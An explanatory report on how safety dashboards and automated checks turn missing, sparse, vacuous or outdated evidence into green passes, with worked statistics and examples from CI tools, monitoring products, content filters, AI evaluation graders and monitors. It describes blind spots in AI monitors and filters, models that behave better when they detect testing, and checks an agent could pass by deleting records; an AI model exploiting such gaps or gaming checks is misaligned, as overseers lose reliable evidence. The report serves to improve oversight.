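# How Operators Misread Safety Dashboards That Report Missing Evidence as a Pass

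## What does it mean for a dashboard to report missing evidence as a pass?

A safety dashboard is a screen that shows the results of many checks on a system, each as a short status, usually a colour, a word or a percentage. Companies that build AI systems can use one to decide whether a new model is fit for release and to monitor the model afterwards. By convention, green means it is safe to go on.

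An operator (here, anyone who acts on what a dashboard shows) normally takes a green mark to mean that somebody checked for a problem and found none. But software can produce the same mark when nobody checked, or when the check could not have found a problem. *Absent evidence* is the general name for these cases, in which little or no evidence supports the displayed pass. The system may still be safe, but the operator does not know whether it is, and nothing on the screen indicates this.

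### Who reads the screens

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the oversight of AI into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. Release reviewers work at the first stage, where they use a model's test results to decide whether it can be released. After release, on-call staff watch for trouble, above all from agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. This monitoring depends on what AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

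On-call staff see only a small part of that evidence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of filters for the company's internal traffic, which starts with probes of the model's internal activity, continues through AI reviewers and investigators, and ends in a human response. IT Brief Australia reported that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the company's monitoring of its internal coding agents, a very small gap that OpenAI disclosed. But responders get no alert about a session the monitor never received, just as they get none about a session it examined and cleared.

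Outside readers have an even harder time spotting the problem. A regulator's analyst, or a customer comparing two suppliers by their published safety scores, can usually see the score but not the logs behind it.

### An example screen

Suppose a release reviewer opens the hypothetical screen below for a new version of a model that is already in limited trial use. The headline reads "6 of 6 passed", and under it are six rows, each with a name and a green tick. The last column of the table is not on the screen, so the reviewer would have to open each record to find what it contains.

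| Row | Check | Shown | Record behind the tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misuse test | Passed | 0 failures in 2,000 runs |
| B | Sabotage test | Passed | 0 failures in 20 runs |
| C | Deception test | Passed | Not run, because its sandbox (a sealed test environment) did not start |
| D | Deployment monitor | Passed | 0 alerts, covering 12% of traffic |
| E | Mathematical guarantee | Passed | The failure probability is at most 1 |
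| F | Further safety test | Passed | Pass obtained on the previous model version |

Only Row A resembles what the reviewer has in mind, and how closely it does depends a good deal on whether the 2,000 runs were like real attempts at misuse.

### From measurement to colour

For row A, testers write prompts that ask for harmful help, software sends them to the model, and a grader marks whether each answer is a failure. The resulting measurement is 2,000 records, each with a prompt, an answer and a mark. Software then divides failures by runs to get a score of 0%, compares the score with the developer's threshold for tolerable failures (say 1%), and stores the word "pass". The display turns the word into a green tick. A *roll-up*, the rule that combines many results into one status or score, counts the ticks and prints "6 of 6", and the reviewer approves the release.

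Each step discards information. The score omits the number of runs, so rows A and B both show 0%. If the software counts only finished runs, the score also omits the ones that crashed. The threshold removes the margin, so a model just under the limit looks the same as one far below it. A display with only green and red has no colour for a test that never started, so a programmer has to choose one of the two or leave the choice to a software default. The roll-up then removes the identity of the rows, and the reviewer has to make assumptions about everything the earlier steps discarded.

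Even a fairly careful score can hide which evidence is missing. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes a metric for how well someone can reconstruct an agent's run from its records. Two real public records both scored 0.458 and had the same counts of each status, but they were missing different things, and the difference showed only in the itemised list of gaps.

*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) defines a mirage as a visualization that seems, on a cursory reading, to support a message that closer examination of the chart, data or process would undermine. The paper traces errors through four stages: curating the data, wrangling it into shape, visualizing it, and reading the result. An error can enter at one stage and mislead nobody until a later one. In the paper's worked example, a chart shows total world energy use falling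 sharply in 2012, but only because far fewer countries have records for that year. The chart doesn't show that records are missing, and switching from the sum to the mean doesn't reveal it either. The line then rises sharply, because the only countries left in the 2012 data are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states that use more energy.

A pass rate can mislead in the same way. If the hardest tests are the most likely to crash, the pass rate among tests that finished will rise as more of the hard ones crash.

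A dashboard can report missing evidence as a pass without anyone acting in bad faith. Dashboards are meant to summarize, and a reviewer with six hundred rows cannot open every record. But this kind of summary makes the results look better than the evidence supports. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported AI outputs into polished artifacts that no longer show their original uncertainty. The paper applies the term to AI-generated answers, but it describes a column of green ticks at least as well when some of them stand for missing evidence.

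### Four kinds of absent evidence

A result is *missing* when the check did not run, crashed, or did not cover the cases in question. In row C, the result is entirely missing because nobody tested this model for deception. In row D, it is partly missing because the monitor examined only 12% of the traffic, so the lack of alerts is not evidence about the other 88%.

Row D involves two measures that are easy to confuse. *Coverage* is the share of relevant cases that a check or monitor examined. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a check flags a problem that is present in what it examines. A monitor could read every message and flag none of the problems in them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists the two as separate claims for independent evaluators to test inside a developer: that monitors run in all internal deployment contexts, and that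 they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. Row D's record shows poor coverage and gives no figure for sensitivity.

Real products routinely have gaps in coverage. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for customers whose software calls the company's models, lists which requests the monitor examines. The monitor covers requests made through one interface, the Responses API, but not those made through another, Chat Completions, although other safety checks still apply to them. A customer who sends everything through Chat Completions will therefore get no alerts from this monitor, however its agents behave. OpenAI discloses this gap in the documentation, but a count of "0 alerts" on the customer's own dashboard will appear without that explanation unless somebody adds it.

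A *low-sample result* comes from a check that ran too few times for a clean outcome to rule out a failure rate that matters. Whether a sample is too small depends on the claim. Twenty clean runs are decent evidence against a model that sabotages every other task, but almost none against one that does so rarely, because it could easily get through 20 runs without sabotaging any. Row B is a low-sample result because a release reviewer is more likely to be worried about rare sabotage. The screen above has no column for the claim, though *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that developers should report every result alongside the claim it supports. The paper also argues that some failure rates are too low for any benchmark of feasible size to certify.

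A result is *vacuous* if the check behind it could not have failed or if its stated bound excludes nothing. Row E is vacuous because every probability is at most 1, so the guarantee holds for even the most dangerous model possible. The term comes from model checking, in which software tests a design against a formal specification. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, repeats a standard example: the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant holds in any system where requests are never sent. More exactly, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and some part of the formula has no effect on whether it does. If there are no requests, the rule still holds when "a grant" is replaced with anything else.

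Vacuous passes are common enough to worry about. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem somewhere. There is also at least one count for AI agents. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj examined the automatic checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks and found 47 vacuous ones in code that had already shipped and passed review. One was meant to confirm that an agent had repaired a set of accounts. It required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the easiest way to pass was to delete all the records.

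Another of their checks was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a file of known law reporters (the series in which courts' decisions appear), so an invented case in a reporter outside the file never matched, and the document passed with no citation examined. This gap is especially serious because a fabricated citation is more likely than a real one to name an unfamiliar reporter. The count of 47 describes one team's code and doesn't show how common the fault is elsewhere, but the reason review missed it is more general. Each condition correctly described what the accounts should look like, and the fault was in how the check behaved when there were no accounts.

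Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check "vacuous" only when it passes because the thing it is meant to check is absent. This report uses the word more broadly, to include a test they describe for a software installer. The test ran against a stand-in built to accept every installation, so it kept passing while real systems were refusing the installation.

An *uncertified result* is an existing result that nobody has shown to be valid for this system, version or claim, though it may be sound for what was tested. Row F is uncertified because the pass belongs to a different model. The pass is still useful evidence, because the new version would probably pass too if the two differ only slightly. But someone still needs to show that they do, and operators can't tell that from the tick.

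The missing argument can be about the whole method. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) to show that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, the covert pursuit of its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises it for relying almost exclusively on behavioural tests without ever arguing that such tests suffice for so severe a claim. The choice of test cases also matters. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found that many kinds of safety case do not specify the coverage or independence of their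 evidence, or its recency, which the reviewer would need to know about row F.

### Omission and commission errors

A wrong tick can cause two kinds of error, which the psychologist Skitka distinguishes in *Automation*, a report for NASA on automated aids of the kind found in cockpits. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person acts on the aid's wrong advice, either without checking the other instruments or even though they contradict it. In a review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that imperfect decision aids lead people to make both kinds of error.

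A reviewer makes an omission error if they overlook a deceptive model because no row turned red. They make a commission error if the screen also displays "Cleared for release" and they obey it even though the failed sandbox's log is open in the next window. A green tick has features of both cases. It is an absence of alarm, but it also reports that a check succeeded, and people may rely on it more for that reason.

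### A false display, or an accurate one that people over-read

Two different faults can lead the reviewer to the same bad approval. Row C is false because it reports a pass that never happened. Row F is false because it appears under the new version's name but reports a test of a different version; a label giving the version tested would make it true. The headline "6 of 6 passed" is also false, because row C did not pass.

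*Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) calls this fault "unsafe completeness", meaning that a system presents an incomplete result as complete. The benchmark tests AI systems that can see only the documents they are authorized to see. In its due-diligence scenario, one baseline silently filtered out the forbidden documents, and another warned that its answer was partial. Both scored 0.583 for the answer itself, but the silent one scored 1.000 for unsafe completeness and the other scored 0.000, because only the second told the reader that something was missing.

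A log can also report missing evidence as a failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an agent process that exited without doing anything because a setting had withheld a variable it needed. The log recorded four failed attempts although there had been no attempts, but this kind of error at least prompts someone to investigate.

The ticks in rows B, D and E, by contrast, are accurate if "passed" means only that each check met its own rule. The sabotage test finished its 20 runs without a failure, the monitor raised no alerts, and the guarantee is mathematically true, so software engineers would find no bug to fix. The reviewer makes the error by concluding that the model does not sabotage, that the traffic is clean, or that somebody has proved the model safe.

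It would be unfair to blame only the reviewer. OpenAI's alerts include a field called `request_paused`. According to the documentation, a value of "true" means the system succeeded in registering a safety block, but does not confirm that execution stopped. The field and its explanation are accurate, but someone who reads only the name at three in the morning will think the agent has stopped. The word "passed" causes the same problem. Whoever chooses these labels knows, or could find out, how a hurried person will read them.

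## How does software turn a check that never ran into green?

Programs that act on a check's result usually need a yes or a no. A build system either merges a change or blocks it, and an alert either fires or doesn't. For a check that never ran, programmers often pick the answer that lets work continue. The sandbox failure behind row C could have become a green tick in several ordinary ways.

### Skipped jobs and empty test suites

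Software teams usually test each change automatically before merging it into the main version of their code. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, a team can mark some of these checks as required, and GitHub then blocks the merge until they pass. But according to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not prevent a merge, even if the check is required.

GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that the result depends on why the job did not run. If GitHub skips a job because of a condition written into it, the job reports success. If GitHub skips the whole workflow (the file that lists the jobs) because the change touches no relevant files, the workflow's checks stay "Pending" and block the merge. If a job depends on another job that failed, GitHub skips the dependent job, which then might not block the merge.

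That last rule could produce row C. Suppose one job starts the sandbox, another runs the deception test inside it, and the team requires only the test. If the sandbox job fails, GitHub skips the test and counts the required check as successful. GitHub's remedy is `always()`, an instruction that makes the test job run regardless of how earlier jobs ended, so that the test job can itself fail.

GitHub records a skipped check as "skipped", one of eight possible conclusions for a finished check, but its merge rule accepts "skipped" and "neutral" along with "success". The rule does not, however, count a pass on an earlier version of the change, so a gate like this would have stopped the case in row F.

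CircleCI, which runs such jobs and sends their results to GitHub, had been reporting skipped jobs as failures. CircleCI's *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* announced that they would be reported as successes in April 2025 to match GitHub's definition. The company postponed the change after users objected, then dropped it because people could have bypassed a required check by skipping it, according to CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*. It decided instead to send no status for a skipped job, which leaves GitHub waiting and the merge blocked.

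A job can also run without testing anything. A test runner is a program that finds a project's tests, runs them, and returns an exit code, which is 0 for success and any other number for failure. Build systems often use only that number to decide whether a job passed. Several runners have returned 0 when they found no tests, because no test had failed.

Until version 3.12, Python's built-in test runner, unittest, reported success even when it ran no tests. Inggs (2024), in *Unittest picking up no test is flagged as a failure*, relays a bug report about a package in Ubuntu, a version of Linux. One of the package's test jobs had run no tests in at least three releases, and Ubuntu had counted each run as a success. When the person who reported the bug tried running the tests, many seemed to fail.

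The push to change unittest came from Debian, another version of Linux. *Unittest*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, includes a proposal on Debian's behalf explaining that packages commonly ran zero tests because nobody had specified where the runner should look. If a new version of a package moved its test files, testing could stop without anyone noticing. According to Python's documentation, the runner now returns 5 when it finds no tests, and *Exit codes* lists the same number for pytest, a popular alternative. At first, the new rule also failed runs in which developers had deliberately skipped every test. This surprised users, and such runs count as successes again, so a suite that skips all 50 of its safety tests still returns 0.

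Other languages and tools have made different choices:

- **Go.** If a developer asks for tests by name and no name matches, Go prints a warning and exits with 0. Go's *proposal* to make this a failure points out that the warning is easy to miss, and that other programs running the tests may drop it. One of Go's own tests expects the output to begin with "ok" and end with "[no tests to run]".
- **CTest.** Kitware's *CTest*, a bug ticket, describes a test program that crashed while CTest was asking it for its list of tests. CTest reported that it had found none and exited with 0. A setting in CMake's *CTEST NO TESTS ACTION* can turn an empty list into an error, though the ticket complains that such a check catches only a symptom of the crash.
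- **Cypress.** This tool for testing websites fails on an empty run, but Shehane (2026), in *Fix Cypress CI failures caused by no spec files found*, introduces an option to pass instead. Some teams filter their tests for each change, or set unreliable ones aside, and can legitimately end up with none. Shehane advises everyone else to leave the option off. With it on, Cypress's online dashboard has no record of an empty run, and only a message in the terminal explains why.

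### Alerts that need data to fire

Most monitoring alerts are thresholds, such as "alert if latency exceeds 2 seconds". In Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, a rule like this is a query that returns every series (a stream of measurements, such as the latency in one region) above the threshold. Prometheus' *Alerting rules* defines an alert as active whenever its query returns at least one result. The query returns nothing when every region is fast, but also when every region has stopped reporting, so no alert fires in either case. If the regions stop reporting while an alert is active, that alert ends too, unless the rule is set to keep firing for a while.

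A counter that splits operations by type has no time series for a given type until the first operation of that type happens (Volz, 2023, *Dealing with Missing Time Series in Prometheus*). This can disable alerts on low rates. It matters less for alerts on high rates, because a high rate guarantees that the series exists. Suppose a team counts its AI monitor's reviews by type of agent and wants a warning whenever the monitor reviews fewer than 100 agent transcripts an hour. If the monitor has reviewed nothing since it started, there is no series to compare with 100, so the alert does not fire.

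Prometheus can detect missing data with `absent()`, which its *Query functions* defines as returning 1 when a query finds nothing. Robust Perception points out that Prometheus has no way to determine which series are meant to exist, so engineers need a separate rule for each job. A heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm, also requires engineers to know which signals to expect.

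Engineers can also fill the gap with a zero, which makes the graph tidier but can make the problem worse. For error counts, Volz suggests falling back on a series called `up`, multiplied by zero. Prometheus records `up` for each server as 1 if it could read the server and 0 if it couldn't, so the product is always zero. A healthy server that has had no errors then correctly shows "0" instead of "No data", but a server that is down can also show "0". A separate alert on `up` would catch the dead server, though somebody looking only at the error panel would have no reason to suspect a problem.

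Other monitoring products let users choose how to treat missing data. The defaults in this table come from Grafana's documentation, Datadog's *Migrating to On Missing Data Configuration*, AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* and Coralogix's *No data state*.

| Product and case | Default when data are missing |
|---|---|
| Prometheus, ordinary threshold rule | No alert |
| Grafana, query returns nothing at all | A separate "No Data" alert |
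| Grafana, one series of several vanishes | Last state for two evaluation intervals, then "Normal" |
| Datadog, sums and counts | Evaluates as 0 (or another default value) |
| Datadog, other aggregations such as averages | Last known status |
| Amazon CloudWatch, most metrics | "INSUFFICIENT_DATA" |
| Amazon CloudWatch, metrics from the DynamoDB database | Current state stays |
| Amazon CloudWatch, one series of several vanishes from a Metrics Insights query | "OK", whatever the setting |
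| Coralogix | The alert resolves to "OK" |

Grafana and CloudWatch handle a total loss of data fairly carefully, but they handle a partial loss much less carefully. In Grafana's own example, latency rises to 3 seconds in two regions and both alerts fire. One region then stops reporting. After two more evaluation intervals, Grafana changes that region's alert to "Normal", sends a notice that the problem is resolved, and removes the alert from the screen. The notice carries the real reason in a "MissingSeries" tag, but an operator will see the tag only if the team has set its notifications to display it. If the region stopped reporting because its servers had collapsed under the load, the on-call engineer receives a notice that the problem is resolved when the outage has just got worse.

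The strictest settings have gaps too. CloudWatch can treat missing points as violations of the threshold, but it checks a longer window than the alarm needs. In one of AWS's examples, an alarm that needs three points checks the last five, of which only the oldest exists. That point is good, so the alarm stays "OK" until the next evaluation, when the point drops out of the window. In Coralogix, log alerts that do not group their results by a field treat an empty result as a count of zero and never apply the no-data setting, although the editor lets users select and save one without a warning.

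Datadog can also calculate a long-run uptime figure from its monitors. Time without data counts as uptime if the team has chosen "Show No Data", but as downtime if it has chosen "Show No Data and Notify". The monitor's status is "No Data" in both cases, so a team could raise its reported uptime just by turning off a notification. Datadog's *Troubleshooting No Data in Monitors* confirms that nobody gets a no-data alert without the "notify" setting.

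These defaults exist for good reasons. Cloud systems start and stop servers as demand changes, and Grafana quietly drops series that disappear so that normal shutdowns don't set off alarms. Some metrics, such as a count of throttled database requests, exist only when something goes wrong. AWS recommends treating missing data as good for that metric, and Datadog argues that an error monitor should show "OK" when there are no errors to count. A false alarm can also do damage if software acts on it. AWS warns that data from a healthy server can briefly stop, so an alarm that reboots servers shouldn't respond to a gap in the data.

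These reasons apply poorly to safety checks. A release evaluation does not shut down at night because demand has fallen, and the developer knows beforehand which tests should run. The argument about errors also assumes that the error recorder is working. A misalignment monitor that writes a record only when it flags something will leave the same empty log whether the agents are behaving well or the monitor has crashed. A team that builds its safety dashboard on one of these products gets defaults chosen for web servers unless it changes them.

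### Filters that let unchecked text through

An alert only reports a problem, while a content filter sits between the model and the user and can block what it detects. The filter's designer has to choose whether a broken filter lets everything through (failing open) or blocks everything (failing closed).

Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. As of November 2025, Microsoft's documentation stated that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, which is known as failing open. The response arrives with HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, and the text looks like any other answer. The only sign that filtering didn't happen is an error object inside the response, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

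An application can easily miss that the filter didn't run. In Microsoft's example of an answer that passed the filter, the response contains no filtering details. Code that searches for a verdict of "harmful" will find none in that response or in an unfiltered one. The field that gives the reason the text ended can also have the same value in both. Microsoft's *Content filtering* recommends checking that there is no error object, so the information is available, but every customer has to write the code that looks for it.

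Suppose a customer's dashboard shows the share of answers the filter blocked. During an outage the filter blocks nothing, so the share falls to zero and the hour looks unusually safe. Failing closed would prevent that, but it would also turn every filter outage into an outage for every application that depends on the service, which is probably why Microsoft chose otherwise. That choice may well be right for a homework helper, but a company that relies on the filter as its main safeguard might prefer the outage.

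### Crashes and unreadable grades in AI evaluations

In an AI evaluation, a test case may involve the model, a sandbox and a grader (often a second model), and any of them can fail. Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, shows how much the handling of these failures matters.

By default, Inspect fails the whole evaluation if one sample (one test case) has an error. Long agent tasks can lose hours of work this way, for example when a sandbox times out, so a setting called `fail_on_error` lets the developer tolerate some number or proportion of failed samples. Inspect then displays a warning and calculates the score from only the samples that finished. A dashboard that copies only the score will not show the warning.

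Grading software can also turn a missing grade into a pass. Inspect's standard model-graded scorer prompts the grading model to end its reply with a line such as "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, then searches for that line. In versions from 2025, if the scorer found no such line, it recorded the answer as incorrect and noted in the explanation that it had found no grade. This rule is cautious on an exam, where it withholds unconfirmed credit, but on a test of dangerous abilities "incorrect" means that the model failed to do the dangerous thing, so a missing grade counts as evidence of safety.

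The grading model may also refuse to grade, and is most likely to refuse when the answer is alarming. Suppose a model gives real help with a weapon in 10 of 200 attempts, and the grader refuses to grade 8 of those 10. The scorer finds no grade in the 8 refusals and marks those answers incorrect, so the recorded rate of dangerous answers is 2 in 200, or 1%, when the true rate is 5%.

Software can also count an empty answer as a pass. According to Microsoft's documentation, when Azure OpenAI's filter blocks a whole answer, the service returns no text and gives "content_filter" as the reason. An evaluation script that searches only the text for harmful content will find none in an empty string, so it will credit the model with a safe answer even though the filter blocked what the model wrote. Evaluation code can avoid these errors by recording "no valid grade" as a separate value, as long as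 the next program does not turn that value back into a pass or drop it from the total.

### Scores that leave out unchecked rules

A standard for computer security shows how that can happen even in a carefully designed format. XCCDF, the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format, is a format for automated checklists, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes. Organisations use it to test whether their computers follow rules such as a minimum password length. Version 1.2, from 2011, has nine possible results for a rule, and it separates most of the cases that a green-and-red screen would merge:

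- "pass" means that the system met the rule's conditions.
- "notchecked" means that the checking software did not evaluate the rule, for instance because it does not support that kind of check.
- "notapplicable" means that the rule does not concern this machine, perhaps because it is for another operating system.
- "error" means that the software could not complete the check, for example because it lacked the necessary privileges.
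- "unknown" means that the testing tool hit a problem and cannot tell what the result was.

XCCDF's scoring then leaves out "notchecked" and "notapplicable" rules, while "error" and "unknown" rules stay in the total but earn no points. Excluding rules that do not apply is sensible, since a Linux server should not lose points over a Windows rule, but excluding unchecked rules is much harder to defend.

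Suppose a machine has 200 equally weighted rules in a single group, and 2 passed while the other 198 were never checked. A roll-up could leave out the unchecked rules (as XCCDF does), count them as failures, or count them as passes (as GitHub does with skipped jobs). The last column shows the result if one of the two passes had been a failure.

| Treatment of the 198 unchecked rules | 2 passes, 0 failures | 1 pass, 1 failure |
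|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| Count them as failures | 2 ÷ 200 = 1% | 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5% |
| Count them as passes | 200 ÷ 200 = 100% | 199 ÷ 200 = 99.5% |

Until a check fails, leaving out the unchecked rules gives the same perfect score as counting them as passes, although it looks more neutral. An operator can't tell from any of the three scores alone that the scan examined only 1% of the rules. Even the 1% in the second row could equally describe a machine that was fully tested and failed nearly every rule.

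XCCDF's alternative scoring models do not fix this. The "absolute" model gives full marks only if every counted rule passes, and both did. The "flat" model adds up the weights of the passed rules, giving 2 out of a maximum of 2. A full scan would have a maximum of 200, so the low maximum is a clue that the scan was incomplete, but a display that converts the score to a percentage hides the maximum.

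The result also depends on which label the scanner gives the 198 checks. If it marks them "error" because it lacked administrator rights, the machine scores 1%. If it marks them "notchecked" because it was too old to support them, the machine scores 100%, even though the scan examined the same two rules in both cases.

### Rules that hold because nothing happened

A check can pass vacuously even if it ran to completion and examined everything it should, as with the rule about requests and grants. Engineers at IBM kept getting such passes when they verified hardware, and *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer et al., 1997) describes an automatic way to find them.

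The method tests the design against two rules. The first is the original, "every request is eventually followed by a grant". The second replaces "a grant" with something that can never be true, so it can hold only if there are no requests. If the design satisfies both rules, the original pass was vacuous.

If the original rule holds and the altered one fails, the pass was not vacuous. The model checker also produces a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the altered rule. This run contains a request, and since the original rule holds, a grant must follow it. Unlike a bare "pass", the run shows engineers a case where the rule applied and the system followed it.

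Beer and colleagues traced vacuous passes to faults in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's environment. That model might, for instance, never send a request. Their 20% estimate for new hardware designs is based on experience at one company in the 1990s, so it is weak evidence about how often AI evaluations pass vacuously.

Suppose an evaluation reports that an agent never sent passwords outside the company in 500 runs. If the agent had no password to send in any of those runs, an agent that leaks every password it finds would have scored just as well.

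## How much does a clean result prove?

Row A of the example screen has 0 failures in 2,000 runs, and row B has 0 in 20. Neither count shows that the model never fails, but a clean result makes high failure rates implausible. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one run, and assume that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of passing one run is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

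(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the true rate is 13.9% for row B and 0.15% for row A. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. It takes 299 clean runs to get the bound below 1%, the developer's threshold in row A.

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so a shortcut for the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983 in a paper called *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues complained that some surgeons were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of operations. They give the rule for samples above 30. For row B, whose sample is smaller, it gives 15%, which is a little too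 high.

With a single clean run, the exact bound is 95%. With no runs at all, as in row C, it is 100%.

The table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would produce the clean results in rows A and B.

| True failure rate | Chance of 0 failures in 20 runs (row B) | Chance of 0 failures in 2,000 runs (row A) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 82% | Practically zero |
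| 0.1% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 82% |

Row A's test has about the same chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs as row B's test has of missing one that happens once in 100 runs.

The 95% confidence level means that, over many tests, the method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time. On a dashboard with 600 rows, that could still mean 30 limits that are too low. The chance that this model's failure rate is under 13.9% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the reviewer knew before the test.

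### Error bars of zero width

Many AI evaluations calculate their error bars with a formula that fails badly on clean results. It takes the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed rate, and multiplies it by about 2. If r is 0, the error bar is 0 as well, so row B would read "0% ± 0%" and look like a certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.)

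The formula also does poorly when results are mixed. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend two other methods: the Wilson interval, which is built into common statistics software, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. For 0 failures in 20 runs, the Bayesian method gives a 95% upper limit of 13.3%, very close to the 13.9% above. They consider the exact method, which gives the zero-failure bound, too cautious in practice. Choosing between these methods matters far less than avoiding "± 0%".

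### What a bound is good for

Whether a limit of 13.9% is low enough depends on the claim. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on automated AI evaluation, measured how often an evaluator accepted a signal where none existed. It found 0 cases among 20 components, calculated the same 13.9% limit as for row B, and reported "SAFETY CONFIRMED". That verdict was legitimate because the paper had set its tolerance at 20% beforehand. The same 20 results would not have confirmed safety at a tolerance of 1%. The paper also notes that the result does not cover kinds of component it had not tested.

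A low upper limit on the failure rate can also allow many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a deployment's failures by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. At row A's limit of 0.15%, a million requests for harmful help would produce about 1,500 failures. This limit is pessimistic, and the true rate may be far lower, but the reviewer can't rule out 1,500 failures from a green tick or even from "0 failures in 2,000 runs".

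The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. In the same paper, one model produced gibberish in about 6% of its answers, while another almost never did but failed to refuse in about 14%. Whether gibberish counts as a failure affects which model looks worse and by how much.

The bound also covers only the failures the grader catches. If row A's grader has a sensitivity of 50%, the test limits the rate of *flagged* failures to 0.15%, but the limit on actual failures is 0.3%.

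### Repeated and similar prompts

AI evaluations probably break the assumption that test runs are independent more often than any other assumption. A tester may send each prompt many times, or write a few templates and vary the wording. If the model handles one run safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra run adds less information than a new prompt would.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested four models, sending each prompt three times. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three tries failed. A few pairs produced most of the failures, and several of these failed all three times. Sending a safe prompt a thousand more times would do little to reveal the dangerous prompts.

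*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If each group has m similar runs, the tester divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The term ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical).

Suppose row A's 2,000 runs were 100 prompts sent 20 times each. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 10.5 and the runs are worth about 190 independent ones. The bound rises from 0.15% to about 1.6%, which is above the developer's 1% threshold. Row A would not support its claim at any ρ above about 0.3. These figures are approximate, and the paper recommends modeling the grouping directly, but it notes that similar prompts always make a clean result less informative.

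A tester can't estimate ρ from a completely clean test, because every result is the same whatever the value of ρ. The tester has to use an estimate from tests that found failures, or a cautious guess.

A human expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the model's last reply, has made one attempt to break the model, not a hundred. Published results can also omit a count that readers need. The model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of bad responses. A reader can estimate how many prompts were dangerous, but not how often a user would see a harmful answer.

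### Test cases unlike real use

The formula treats the test prompts as a random sample of the situations that matter. Nobody has a complete list of future misuse attempts to sample from, so testers write prompts they hope are similar.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two public benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similar wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, but they are meant to imitate real attacks, and the comparison doesn't show whether they do. According to the paper, there is no known large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

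More runs can't close the gap between the failure rate on the test and the rate in use. A model could be safe on every prompt the testers would think of but dangerous on a type of request they never include. A million clean runs would then show that the failure rate on the test is very low, but the rate in use could still be anywhere up to 100%. The same is true if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

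### Stopping when the results look good

Stopping early is harmless in the special case where a team counts every run from the first and stops before any failure. The zero-failure bound still holds for the runs completed, because a model with a failure rate above the bound would rarely have started with so many clean runs.

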